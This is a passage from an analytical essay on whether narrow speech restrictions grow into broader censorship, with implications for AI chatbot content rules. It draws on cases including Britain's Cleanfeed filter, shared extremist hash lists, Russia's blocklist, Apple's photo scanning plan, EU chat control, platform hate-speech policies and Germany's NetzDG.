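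When only one country has changed, researchers can use the synthetic control method, which compares it with a weighted average of other countries. They choose the weights so that the average's past matches that of the country being studied. *Terrorism and internet censorship* applies the method to France, where censorship rose after several large attacks. To test for slippage, a researcher would study the effect of the first narrow rule instead of the attacks. She would also have to decide which countries to include in the average, and Meserve and Pemstein (2017), in *Google Politics*, offer some guidance. Using data on governments' requests to Google, they found that democracies censored more when they faced internal dissent and when their economies produced a lot of intellectual property, and less when they had proportional electoral systems. A researcher who ignored these differences could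 easily mistake the effect of a country's politics for the effect of its first rule.

The study closest to Volokh's question is about smoking. Shipan and Volden asked whether city smoking rules make a statewide law more likely (a "snowball effect") or less likely, because the cities that most wanted action already have it (a "pressure valve"). They followed three types of law in all 50 states from 1975 to 2000 and checked each year whether states that lacked a given law adopted it, which gave them 2,256 observations.

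City rules had no clear effect on average across the states, but that average combined two opposite effects. The pressure valve was stronger in just over half of the states, the two effects roughly balanced in about a third, and the snowball was stronger in the rest. The states where the snowball was stronger had more professional legislatures, with higher salaries, larger staffs and longer sessions. Where legislators had no salary, the yearly chance of a statewide restaurant law fell from 4 per cent to almost nothing as the share of the population covered by city rules rose from zero to half. Where they earned $70,000, the chance rose from under 2 per cent to over 16 per cent.

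These laws spread to more people without covering a new kind of conduct, and none of them restricted speech, so the numbers don't apply to AI, though the pattern might. AI companies' own rules could convince legislators that no law is needed or give them a template for one. Which happens may depend on whether the legislature has the staff to study the rules.

Since 2003, psychologists have done a fair amount of research on how people judge slippery-slope arguments and how categories expand. Researchers have also measured the effects of particular speech rules. But no one seems to have counted narrow speech rules, including those that stayed narrow, and compared the places that adopted them with similar places that never did.

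### Search engine, publisher or social network?

For AI, even the choice of comparison is open to dispute. Suppose that chatbots with a narrow weapons rule have a 0.40 chance of coming under broad political restrictions within five years. To find how much the rule adds to that risk, we have to estimate what would have happened to similar services without it, and there are at least three possible comparisons.

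A chatbot resembles a search engine in that it answers one person's query and governments can ask its owner to remove content. It resembles a publisher in that the company shapes the words and may be held responsible for them. It resembles a social network in that it has a huge number of users, written content policies and pressure groups that watch those policies. Suppose the chance of broad political restrictions is 0.40 with the narrow rule, and that without it the chance is 0.30 for search engines, 0.05 for publishers and 0.35 for social networks. The rule then adds a risk of 0.10, 0.35 or 0.05. With a benefit of 10 from the rule and a harm of 50 from broad restrictions, the rule is worth adopting if chatbots are like search engines or social networks, but not if they are like publishers.

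Andreessen's forecast also depends on the choice of comparison, since he bases it on the history of social networks. A newspaper can refuse to print bomb-making instructions for decades and still publish fierce political argument. If a chatbot is more like a newspaper than a social network, his forecast is probably too pessimistic.

The most useful comparison depends on how the first restriction is supposed to lead to the second. If the worry is that governments will send more and more removal requests, search engines are the better guide, because they have long received them. If the worry is that fear of lawsuits will make a company refuse anything close to the restricted material, publishers are a closer match. If the worry is that groups will demand the protection another group already has, social networks are the obvious comparison, though their users insult one another in public and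 most conversations with a chatbot are private. An argument that switches between these comparisons partway through deserves suspicion.

Other AI companies are in some ways a better comparison than any of these, but there are only a few large ones, they watch one another's policies, and the same scandals and elections affect them all. If one company adopts a rule in March and its rivals have all copied it by June, there is no company left without the rule to compare them with.

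## Were filters built for one kind of content later used for others?

Internet filters are a good test of the cost-lowering mechanism because adding an item to an existing filter's list costs very little. The best-documented case is from Britain, and the judge in it explained his reasons publicly.

### From child abuse images to pirated films

In 2004 the British internet provider BT introduced Cleanfeed, a system that blocks web pages on a list of pages containing child sexual abuse images. A charity, the Internet Watch Foundation, updates the list twice a day. Cleanfeed picks out requests to servers that host a listed page, then checks those requests against the full page addresses, so that other pages on the same servers aren't blocked. BT spent a six-figure sum on it.

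People saw at the time that copyright owners might want to use BT's Cleanfeed filter. McIntyre (2011), in *Newzbin2*, recalls a BT director telling other providers that copyright owners were unlikely to choose BT as the company to sue, and that if the pressure to extend Cleanfeed became too great, BT would "simply cancel the project".

Seven years later, six film studios asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The studios had already won a case against the site's predecessor, which unknown operators then revived offshore. According to SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011), their draft order stated that BT would comply if it used Cleanfeed. A film industry representative said the studios had picked BT because it was the largest provider and already had the technology.

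Mr Justice Arnold granted the order in July 2011 because it only required BT to use "an existing technical solution which BT already employs for a different purpose", and because BT had not called the cost excessive. *Court Ruling Forces UK ISP BT to Block Piracy Websites* (MarkJ, 2011) quotes his view that the cost would be "modest and proportionate". BT later estimated it at about £5,000 initially and £100 for each update. McIntyre argues that because BT already had Cleanfeed, its filter for child abuse images, it could no longer argue that there was no clear legal basis for imposing a blocking system or that its obligations would be unclear. By then, cancelling Cleanfeed would have meant letting those images through again.

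So BT's filter meets the first two tests for causation, since the new order reused the tool and the judge cited it. The third test is whether the same thing would have happened without Cleanfeed. Britain gave the High Court power to order copyright blocking in 2003, a year before Cleanfeed existed. What the other large providers used is also relevant, and Arnold (2014) described it in *Cartier International AG & Ors v British Sky Broadcasting Ltd & Ors*.

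| Provider | System for the child abuse list | System for copyright orders |
|---|---|---|
| BT | Cleanfeed | Cleanfeed, later joined by a second system that also runs parental controls |
| Virgin | Web Blocker 2 | The same system, modified |
| Sky | Mohawk | Hawkeye, which Sky developed in 2011 only for these orders |
| TalkTalk | Detica | A separate system it had bought for parental controls |
| EE | A separate system | A system supplied by BT |

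Sky already had a child abuse filter but still spent a six-figure sum on a new system for copyright, which suggests that copyright blocking did not depend on reusing a filter like BT's Cleanfeed. Sky and the other providers are not an independent comparison, though, because they received their orders after the studios had won against BT, and they did not oppose them. Slippage from child abuse to copyright is plausible, since Cleanfeed made the first order easier to win and probably brought it sooner, but the studios had a legal route to that order even without Cleanfeed.

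### From films to counterfeit watches

Trade marks came next, when Richemont, which owns the Cartier and Montblanc brands, asked the court to make the five largest providers block six websites selling counterfeits. Parliament had passed no law for this, so Arnold relied on the court's general power to issue injunctions, interpreted in the light of EU law. The lawyers knew of no earlier order of this kind anywhere in the EU, except possibly one in Denmark.

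Arnold reasoned that one more order would cost the providers relatively little because they had already made much of the investment for the child abuse list and parental controls. The copyright orders also supplied the wording and a way of dividing the costs. Here a judge described the cost-lowering mechanism himself, and almost nobody had reached the same result without the earlier steps. This shows slippage, though the result was a block on shops selling fake watches, which is not censorship.

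The growth in blocking orders was limited. By October 2014 courts had ordered providers to block about 40 piracy sites, and applications for another 36 were waiting. Arnold had predicted in 2011 that there would be no flood of applications, and he thought he had been right. He was less confident about trade marks, because Richemont alone had confirmed about 46,000 infringing websites. Applicants were deterred mainly by the cost. Film studios paid about £14,000 per site for an order and about £3,600 a year to update it. In 2018 the Supreme Court raised applicants' costs by ruling that an innocent provider should normally recover its compliance costs from the rights holder, as CMS Law-Now's *Supreme Court shifts the cost burden for blocking orders* (2018) explains.

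Lawful sites were sometimes blocked by mistake. In August 2013 a faulty notice from football's Premier League led BT and Virgin to block the website of the *Radio Times*, a television magazine, for four days. In 2022 Britain made providers block the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, but it acted under sanctions law after the invasion of Ukraine, and the EU did much the same. Neither case shows that Cleanfeed led to political censorship.

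### The shared list of extremist files

Hash matching, a different kind of filter, turns each banned file into a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares new uploads with a shared list of hashes. It finds only copies of files that somebody has already judged. Microsoft's PhotoDNA uses this method to find child abuse images, with a list run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American charity.

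In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a similar list for terrorist images and videos. *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep* (Citron, 2018) gives the fullest account of how this came about and where it might lead. Citron, a law professor who was also an unpaid adviser to Twitter and Facebook, defines censorship creep as the expansion of speech policies beyond their original goals.

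Her account starts in 2008, when Senator Joseph Lieberman demanded that YouTube remove hundreds of Al-Qaeda videos. YouTube took down about 80 and left many others up, and because of the First Amendment Lieberman had little to threaten it with. European officials had more power, and after the terrorist attacks of 2015 they warned the companies of heavy penalties. In May 2016 the four companies promised the European Commission that they would review reports of hate speech within 24 hours. They still resisted a shared list, because executives worried that nobody agreed on what counted as terrorist speech and that governments might use the list to silence critics. About six months later they announced the list, one day before the Commission published a report criticising them for reviewing only 40 per cent of hate speech reports on time.

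Citron expects creep partly because the agreement's definitions are vague. It covers speech "inciting hatred", which an official could apply to criticism of the Catholic Church for hiding child abuse. Eleanor Roosevelt objected to a similar definition in the 1940s because dictators could use it against dissent. When twelve organisations tested the companies by reporting posts they considered hateful, the companies removed about 5 per cent of the posts reported by some organisations and about 60 per cent of those reported by others. Citron thinks the creep has already begun, because the EU's justice commissioner complained that the companies had failed to remove "fake news" and online radicalisation as well as illegal hate speech.

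Another reason is that platforms' own rules apply worldwide. A platform can block a post in France alone if a French court finds it illegal, but it normally removes a post everywhere if it breaks the terms of service. The companies said that each of them would check a listed file against its own rules before removing it, but Citron doubts that small firms could afford to. They would probably delete whatever matched, and a government that got one file onto the list could then remove it from much of the internet.

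The last reason is secrecy. Officials who report a post through a company's complaints system leave no court record. An author may notice that a post is gone but will find it very hard to learn that a shared list was responsible. Citron's suggested remedies include clearer definitions and special scrutiny of government requests.

Citron's account is stronger on the pressure than on the results. The commissioner's complaint shows an official asking for more, but Citron gives no example of the list being used against dissent. She also reports evidence on the other side. The child abuse list had not spread to other material, which she attributes to a clear definition and an expert body in charge, and Google had refused to remove the film *Innocence of Muslims* in the United States.

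One detail in her footnotes suggests that lower costs don't fully explain the spread of filtering. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who worked on PhotoDNA, helped develop a version for terrorist imagery and offered it to the companies. He told them it would make the removals they were already doing faster and cheaper, but they didn't want it and accepted the idea only under threat. Many removals happened without the tool. A British police unit alone secured the removal of 249,091 items between 2010 and 2015. The child abuse list plausibly helped lead to the extremist one, because it supplied the method and the argument that the method worked, but official pressure did more.

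The extremist list then grew. It had concentrated on groups that the United Nations lists as terrorists, which were mostly Islamist. After a white supremacist filmed himself murdering worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, the companies began sharing hashes of attackers' footage, whatever the attackers' affiliation. In 2021 the industry body that runs the list announced that it would add attackers' manifestos and extremist groups' publications and links, which would bring in more far-right material. Each extension used the same list and member companies. The attacks were a cause too, and each company would probably have removed the Christchurch video on its own. But the companies probably wouldn't have built a shared list from scratch for manifestos, so this is a case of slippage. Some of the material is lawful in the United States, which brings the list closer to censorship by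 companies than Cleanfeed came. There is no clear evidence of slippage to ordinary political dissent, though outsiders would struggle to detect it, given Citron's point about secrecy.

### Russia's blocklist

In July 2012, Russia's parliament passed a law creating a national register of banned web pages, which supporters presented as a way to protect children. Without going to court, officials could add pages that contained child pornography, explained how to make or get drugs, or encouraged suicide. Russian-language Wikipedia shut down for a day in protest, warning that the law could lead to wider censorship.

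Russia's website blocking expanded to opposition politics in less than two years. In 2013 parliament extended blocking to pirated films. From February 2014, another law let the prosecutor general have sites blocked without a court order for "extremism" or for calls to riot or join unauthorised protests. In March 2014 the authorities blocked three opposition news sites and the blog of Alexei Navalny, the best-known opposition politician. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, they blocked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and many independent news outlets.

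The government clearly reused the child protection filter. The same regulator, Roskomnadzor, ran the blocking, internet providers already had to obey its lists, and parliament put the new powers into the same statute as the old ones. But it is doubtful that the government needed the child protection law to obtain those powers. Putin had returned to the presidency in May 2012 after the largest protests in years. Within about two months parliament passed several measures that did not depend on a filter. It raised fines for unauthorised protests, made defamation a crime again and required some organisations that received foreign money to register as "foreign agents".

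Part of Russia's 2012 law was too broad from the start. It let officials register for blocking any page that a court had declared illegal to distribute, and Russian courts had already been ordering providers to block "extremist" material. In 2010, a court in Komsomolsk-on-Amur told a local provider to block all of YouTube because of one video. Using this part of the law against political material therefore did not require a slippery slope.

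Britain, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland all had blocking systems for child abuse material before Russia did, and none turned them into a general blocklist for opposition politics. China and Iran censored political sites heavily without starting from a modest child protection filter. Whether a country ends up blocking its opposition seems to depend mostly on who governs it and whether courts and voters can stop them. Slippage in Russia is plausible, since a working register made political blocking easier and probably earlier, but the added risk was likely small because the government wanted the power badly enough to build a blocking system anyway.

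The comparison isn't entirely reassuring for democracies, because a later government with only a mild interest in censorship might inherit the register. We can't learn much about that case from Russia, because its government was so determined to censor.

### Apple's plan to scan phones

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a list of hashes of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. After about 30 matches, Apple's staff would review the account. To stop any one government from adding hashes of other images, Apple said it would use only hashes supplied by at least two child safety organisations in different jurisdictions.

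Critics replied that a phone can't determine what a hash depicts, so the same software could search for a protest poster just as well. A group of cryptography and security researchers argued that year that scanning on the device is in practice bulk interception spread across every device, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Apple answered that it would refuse any government demand to add other content. It paused the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022.

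In 2023 a child safety group called the Heat Initiative pressed Apple to bring the plan back. Apple's director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, refused, partly because it could create a "slippery slope of unintended consequences". Scanning for one type of content, he wrote, "opens the door for bulk surveillance" and could create a desire to search other messaging systems. Two years earlier Apple had said its promise to refuse demands to expand the scanning was a sufficient safeguard. BT had made a similar promise about Cleanfeed, but a court order overrode it.

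Apple's change of mind is useful evidence of what an engineer who has designed such a system thinks could go wrong, but it doesn't show that anything would have. Privacy is one of Apple's selling points, so the company had good commercial reasons to drop a plan that had angered its customers. Because the phones never ran the scan, the case doesn't show slippage, but it does show that a company can still abandon A before launch, when nobody yet relies on it.

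Demand for scanning continued after Apple put its plan on hold. In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that could have required messaging services to look for child abuse material even in encrypted messages.

### Europe's courts and message scanning

The Newzbin2 order had to comply with EU law, which bars member states from imposing a general obligation on providers to monitor everything they carry. BT relied on this rule and lost because, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary of the ruling, an order against one named site did not require general monitoring.

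A few months later the EU's Court of Justice used the same rule to stop a much broader filter. A Belgian court had ordered the provider Scarlet to examine all its customers' traffic for music belonging to SABAM, a copyright society, indefinitely and at Scarlet's own expense. The Court of Justice ruled in November 2011 that EU law forbids such an order, and in 2012 it ruled the same way for Netlog, a social network. In these cases the copyright owners asked for B directly, and the court refused. The rule stops indiscriminate filtering but not the steady addition of named sites, and it is somewhat flexible. In 2019 the court let national courts order Facebook to remove posts equivalent to one already found defamatory, provided Facebook didn't have to make its own assessment of them.

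In 2021 the EU temporarily allowed providers to scan messages for child sexual abuse. The permission was due to end in 2024, but legislators extended it to April 2026 and, after it lapsed, restored it in July 2026. Kurier's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“* (2026) gives Outlook, Gmail and Instagram as examples of services that can use it. The permission now runs until April 2028 and expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

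The permanent law has been getting narrower. In November 2025 the member states' governments dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages, although critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) say the new text would still press companies to scan "voluntarily". By June 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages. France presents this as a concession to the European Parliament, which had refused to discuss detection unless encryption was protected.

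The remaining dispute is over what providers may look for and in whose messages. At least nine governments want to allow searches for known images, new images and grooming (adults approaching children online to abuse them), according to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November described in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control*. Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require prior approval. Rudl (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that talks in September ended without agreement on scanning private chats. Negotiators are due to meet again on 8 December.

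Hash matching can find known images, but finding new ones or detecting grooming requires software that infers what a picture or conversation means. This software makes more mistakes than hash matching, and its operator could retrain it for another subject.

After five years the law still covers only child sexual abuse, so there is no evidence here of scanning spreading to other kinds of content so far. The Commission's attempt to extend scanning to encrypted messages has failed for now. The first temporary permission plausibly made the later ones more likely, because providers had built their systems around it and child protection groups could point to what would stop when it expired.

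## Have social media companies' rules kept growing?

Andreessen based his warning about AI on the rules of social media companies. These rules are a good place to look for slippage because a company can ban a new kind of post just by editing a web page. The large platforms did this repeatedly for about fifteen years. Since late 2022, several have dropped or loosened rules on political speech, while their limits on what teenagers see have kept expanding.

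### Counting the rules

The best measurement of the growth is *Scope Creep* (2023), by Mchangama, Fanlo and Alkiviadou, which traces the hate speech rules of Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok, Tumblr, Twitter and YouTube from each platform's launch to March 2023. Most of the old texts come from the Wayback Machine, which stores past copies of web pages, so some of the dates may be off by up to a year.

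The researchers counted a rule if it used "hate" or "hatred" to describe speech or content, or if it banned threats, attacks, slurs or similar content aimed at people because of their identity. They did not count general bans on offensive posts. For each rule, they recorded every kind of content it named and the number of protected characteristics it listed, meaning traits such as race or religion for which users may not attack people. The table shows how many of the eight platforms had rules naming each kind of content.

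| Kind of content | 2014 | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful speech or content | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Threats or incitement to violence over identity | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Support for organised hate | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Dehumanising language | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Slurs | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Denying or mocking historical atrocities | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Harmful stereotypes | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Conspiracy theories about protected groups | 0 | 0 | 2 |

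The average policy listed fewer than five protected characteristics before 2011, eight by 2017 and twelve by 2020. Later additions included caste, pregnancy and veteran status. Reddit was the only platform that didn't widen its policy after adopting it.

The Future of Free Speech, which published the study, campaigns against broad speech rules. But the researchers put their coding online, so anyone can check the counts. The counts are harder to interpret. A rule against "content that is hateful" names no characteristics and so scores zero, although a moderator could apply it to almost anything. The average also rises when a newcomer adopts a long list of characteristics, even if no existing policy changes. And companies give moderators internal guidelines that outsiders can't normally read, so the published rules don't fully show how moderators decide.

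### Facebook's rules, year by year

The Future of Free Speech traces changes in Facebook's rules on hateful content. In 2005 the site banned content that was "hateful, or racially, ethnically or otherwise objectionable". In 2009 it shortened this to "hateful". Its first Community Standards, published in 2011, barred users from "singling out" people on nine grounds. A year later Facebook narrowed the ban to attacking people on those grounds. It added gender identity to the list in 2015 and banned support for organised hate groups in 2017.

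In 2018 Facebook defined "attack" for the first time and sorted attacks into three tiers. It also added caste and immigration status to the list. In the study's coding, Facebook's rules added eight kinds of content that year, including slurs, cursing and calls for segregation. Some of these additions were probably existing rules that Facebook had not made public before. In April 2018 it published the guidelines its moderators had been using, and it had already instructed moderators to delete slurs, cursing and calls for exclusion, according to training documents that ProPublica obtained in 2017. The older rules also covered opinions. Facebook removed an activist's post saying that all white people are racist, but left up a congressman's call to kill "radicalised" Muslims because that post targeted only a subgroup of Muslims.

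Facebook's changes in 2020 are better evidence of real growth. The company protected age in March and occupation in September, each only when a post also attacked another characteristic. It banned harmful stereotypes in August and Holocaust denial in October. Then it pulled back a little. In June 2021 it explained that the policy covered attacks on people, and covered attacks on concepts or institutions only if they were likely to contribute to imminent harm, intimidation or discrimination. That November it exempted satire, after the Oversight Board reversed the company's removal of a meme about Turkey and the Armenian genocide. The number of characteristics Facebook protected went from two in 2005 to none in 2009, nine in 2011, fourteen in 2020 and thirteen in 2023.

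Facebook's removals did not closely track changes in its rules. It took action on fewer than 5 million hateful posts in the last quarter of 2017, more than 30 million in early 2021 and a little over 10 million in late 2022. The number barely changed when Facebook introduced the 2018 definition, and it rose sharply in the spring of 2020, before the ban on stereotypes. Facebook credited better classifiers for that rise. For most users, the software probably mattered more than the wording of the rules.

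### Twitter, YouTube and Meta loosen their rules

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022. Within weeks the company stopped enforcing its ban on misleading claims about Covid-19. In February 2023 it cut its hateful conduct policy to a fraction of its length, but The Future of Free Speech found that the policy's scope hardly changed, partly because another policy still covered the threats it deleted. In April the company quietly dropped its ban on deliberately misgendering transgender people.

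Enforcement changed far more than the written rules did. Twitter reported suspending about 105,000 accounts for hateful conduct in the second half of 2021. In its first full transparency report under Musk, X reported about 2,400 such suspensions for the first half of 2024, even though total suspensions had risen from 1.6 million in the first half of 2022 to 5.3 million. Musk also added restrictions. In December 2022, Twitter suspended an account that tracked his private jet and banned posts giving people's live locations.

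In December 2020, YouTube banned false claims that fraud had decided past American presidential elections. It dropped the rule in June 2023, saying the ban might curtail political speech without meaningfully reducing the risk of violence. It later dropped its rule on Covid-19 misinformation too. The New York Times reported in 2025 that YouTube had told moderators to leave up videos in the public interest if no more than half of the content broke its rules, up from a quarter. That September, the company told a congressional committee that it would let people return if they had lost their channels under the discarded rules.

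The largest change came at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. On 7 January 2025 it announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and replace it with notes written by users. It also stopped searching automatically for less serious violations and now mostly waits for users to report them. Isaac and Schleifer (2025), in *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term*, reported that Meta's executives had been trying to repair relations with conservatives since the 2024 election.

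Meta rewrote its hate speech rules at the same time. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, the new rules let users argue for excluding people from the military, teaching jobs or bathrooms because of their gender or sexual orientation. They also drop a ban on comparing people to filth because of a protected characteristic. Meta kept its bans on slurs and Holocaust denial, so it did not return to the rules of 2009. It loosened its rules mainly on subjects that the incoming administration cared about, which is why EFF thinks Meta wanted to appease that administration more than to defend free expression.

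### Meta's own figures

Meta's regular statistics show some of the effects of the change. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be mistakes. It then switched off some of its most error-prone systems and required more confidence before removing a post. By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States. Users appealed against fewer removals, and Meta restored fewer posts. By the summer, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), it had cut weekly mistakes by more than 75 per cent.

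A fall in mistakes doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. If a company removes 100 posts and 15 are mistakes, it can halve its mistakes by removing only 50 posts, even with the same error rate. Meta was removing less. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook took down 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025, its lowest figure since 2018 and about a tenth of the 2021 peak. Most of the fall from that peak had happened by late 2022, well before Meta changed its rules.

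The share of removals that Meta got right is a better measure of accuracy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it above 90 per cent on Facebook and 87 per cent on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at a little over 90 per cent on both platforms by the middle of 2026. The estimate for December 2024 implies a share between 80 and 90 per cent, so accuracy has improved, but by much less than the fall in mistakes suggests.

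Graphic violence also became more common on Facebook after Meta loosened enforcement. At the end of 2024, it made up 0.06 to 0.07 per cent of what people viewed. By the second quarter of 2026, the figure was 0.20 to 0.21 per cent, about three times as high. Meta attributed a rise in mid-2025 to its own changes, another that autumn to a new way of labelling samples, and the rise in 2026 to real-world events. Bullying rose slightly on Facebook at first, and Meta described most other problems as stable.

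SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, doubts that the figures from before and after January 2025 are comparable, because Meta changed what it was measuring. A post that insults a group in a way Meta now permits no longer counts as a violation. This objection is strongest for hate speech, where Meta rewrote the rules, and weaker for graphic violence.

### What kept growing

Meta kept adding limits for teenagers while it relaxed its rules for adults. In *New Protections to Give Teens More Age-Appropriate Experiences on Our Apps* (2024), it announced that it would hide more sensitive content from teenagers on Facebook and Instagram. In October 2025 it introduced stricter "13+" settings for teenagers on Instagram. In June 2026 it extended these settings to teenagers on Facebook and Messenger worldwide (*New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally*). Facebook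 now hides unsuitable posts from them and limits their contact with pages and groups that mainly share such material, and Messenger limits their ability to open links to it.

Meta also began to restrict posts that break no rule. Manila Bulletin's *Meta rolls out new teen protections globally across Instagram, Facebook, and Messenger* (2026) describes a feature that stops teenagers from repeatedly seeing the same kind of borderline content, even if each post is acceptable alone. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta’s Teen Safeguards on Facebook, Instagram Apply Only to US* (2026) reports that in August Meta limited American teenagers' time in the apps and their ability to switch off safety settings.

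In November Meta extended its AI system for guessing which Instagram accounts belong to people aged 13 to 17 to the whole world. EconoTimes' *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide* (2026) says that the system applies teen settings to these accounts even if the user has given an adult's birth date, and that Meta expects to place millions more teenagers under those settings. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager will also have teen settings until the error is fixed.

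In less than three years, a limit on some sensitive posts spread to more services, more kinds of post and more people. Each step used the same teen accounts and settings, so the earlier steps probably made the later ones easier. But outside pressure is an obvious alternative explanation, because lawsuits and legislators were pressing every large platform to protect children, and YouTube began estimating American users' ages with AI in 2025. *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the latest change, which Meta made under a legal settlement over social media harms. That change gives teenagers a choice and doesn't block anything. Meta has also not used the teen settings as a reason to restrict adults' political speech, which it made easier in the same period.

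Rules against some other kinds of content also tightened. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed more than 344,000 advertisements for "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). In 2025 it set up a team to find drug traffickers and people smugglers, including those working across the US-Mexico border. Stopping them was also a priority of the new US administration, though Meta presented the team's work as part of a long-standing effort against illegal drugs.

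### Tumblr bans sex, then lets some of it back

In November 2018 Apple removed the blogging site Tumblr from its app store after child sexual abuse images got past Tumblr's filters. Within three weeks Tumblr announced a ban on nearly all nudity and sex, which it had allowed since 2007. The ban had little to do with party politics. Tumblr's classifiers flagged many harmless pictures, and many users left. In 2019 Verizon sold the site to Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com. Automattic allowed nudity again in November 2022, but not explicit sex. Two months earlier its chief executive, Matt Mullenweg, had explained that app stores and payment companies made the policy from before the ban impossible.

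Tumblr's narrow rule against child abuse images contributed to its ban on lawful pictures without changing anyone's view of nudity. Tumblr couldn't reliably separate the illegal images from the rest, and the easiest way to satisfy Apple was to remove nearly everything. The same reasoning led a city attorney to take down an Impressionist nude. Twitter and Reddit also banned child abuse images and relied on the same app stores, but they continued to allow adult content. The narrow rule therefore probably added little risk of a broader ban unless enforcement failed and a powerful distributor punished the failure.

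### What moved the rules up and down

Some of the pressure for more rules came from advertisers. In July 2020, more than 1,200 businesses and civil society groups joined a pause in advertising on Facebook, and within three months the company announced new bans on stereotypes and Holocaust denial. In Tech Policy Press' *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes That Transcend Politics*, a former member of Meta's content policy team writes that people inside and outside the company also used the pandemic, the unrest after George Floyd's death and the 2020 election to argue for more restrictions. Governments contributed too, through the EU's 2016 code of conduct and later laws. But Mchangama and colleagues found that the rules grew both before and after Germany's 2017 law on platforms, so that law can't explain the whole trend.

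Owners and elections did more to loosen the rules. Musk loosened Twitter's rules even though many advertisers left. City AM's *Zuckerberg’s Meta drops fact checking filters in return to ‘free speech’* reports that Zuckerberg called the recent American elections a "cultural tipping point" towards speech. On the day of Meta's announcement, a reporter asked Trump whether the company was responding to his past threats against Zuckerberg, and Trump answered, "Probably." YouTube's first step towards looser rules came under a Democratic president and well before the 2024 election, so elections don't explain everything either.

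None of these causes requires one restriction to have led to the next. Facebook did reuse its tools, since it could add caste to its list of protected characteristics with one word and rely on the moderators it already had. But we lack evidence that earlier bans persuaded anyone to support later ones. The clearest change of mind on record is Zuckerberg's. He had argued that Facebook should not remove Holocaust denial, but he reversed himself in October 2020, citing data that showed a rise in antisemitic violence. He mentioned that Facebook's wider hate speech policies had also evolved, but he didn't give that as his reason. Mchangama and colleagues suggest that "censorship envy" may have lengthened the lists, but they offer no case of a group winning protection that way, and they say their study doesn't establish causes.

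The companies that adopted hate speech rules late are the most useful comparison. Facebook reached ten protected characteristics in 2015, after ten years of piecemeal changes, and still had ten in 2017. Twitter had no explicit hate speech rule until that year, and its first one also protected ten. Reddit waited until 2020 and also began with a long list. So a company could adopt a broad rule without first having a narrow one. That makes it unlikely that each company's early rules were the main cause of its later, broader ones, though a slope across the industry is still possible. Mchangama and colleagues think Twitter and Reddit may have used the older platforms' policies as a blueprint. If they did, Facebook's gradual additions made broad rules more likely at those companies too.

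Seven of the eight platforms widened their hate speech rules. On that evidence, someone in 2011 would have been right to predict that the rules would grow. But the prediction that nothing could stop them was wrong, since YouTube dropped its rule on election claims on 2 June 2023, four days before Andreessen published his essay calling the slope inevitable.

The record seems to show separate trends for different kinds of content rather than one slope. Rules on sexual images of children and on what teenagers may see have mostly tightened, under steady pressure that few people oppose. Rules on lawful adult material have depended on app stores and payment companies. Rules on political opinion and disputed facts grew until about 2021 and then shrank, as different people gained influence over the companies. It is too early to call that a cycle, because there has been only one rise and one fall,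 and several rules added during the rise, including the bans on slurs and dehumanising language, stayed in place through the fall.

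## Have governments widened narrow rules on online speech and AI output?

Legal restrictions may be harder to reverse than platform rules once they have grown, because a government has to repeal or amend a law, while a platform can edit a web page. When Germany's parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) in 2017, critics feared that platforms would delete too much and that authoritarian governments would copy the law.

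### A German law grows, then gives way

Hateful posts spread in Germany after about a million asylum seekers began arriving in 2015. German ministers first relied on a voluntary code agreed to by technology companies, but were unhappy with the results. NetzDG, which took full effect in January 2018, required social networks with more than two million users in Germany to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and other unlawful posts generally within seven days. Fines could reach €50 million. The law created no new speech crimes and applied only to posts that already broke certain sections of the Criminal Code. These covered incitement to hatred, but also insult and defamation of religion.

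The companies' figures show little sign of the predicted surge in deletions. *The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Alkiviadou, 2020) reports that in the first half of 2020 Twitter removed 16 per cent of the items users reported under the law, and YouTube 23 per cent. Facebook removed 2,308 items under the law in those six months, but more than 20 million worldwide under its own hate speech rules in the second quarter alone. Mchangama and Alkiviadou think the law mattered mainly because it pushed companies to tighten their own standards. That may be right, although Facebook credited better software for the rise in its removals.

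Daniel Holznagel, a judge who helped draft NetzDG, goes too far when he writes in The Future of Free Speech's 2023 survey that the statistics have proved the fear of over-deletion unfounded. The companies don't publish the posts they delete, and a low removal rate can't show that the removed posts were illegal.

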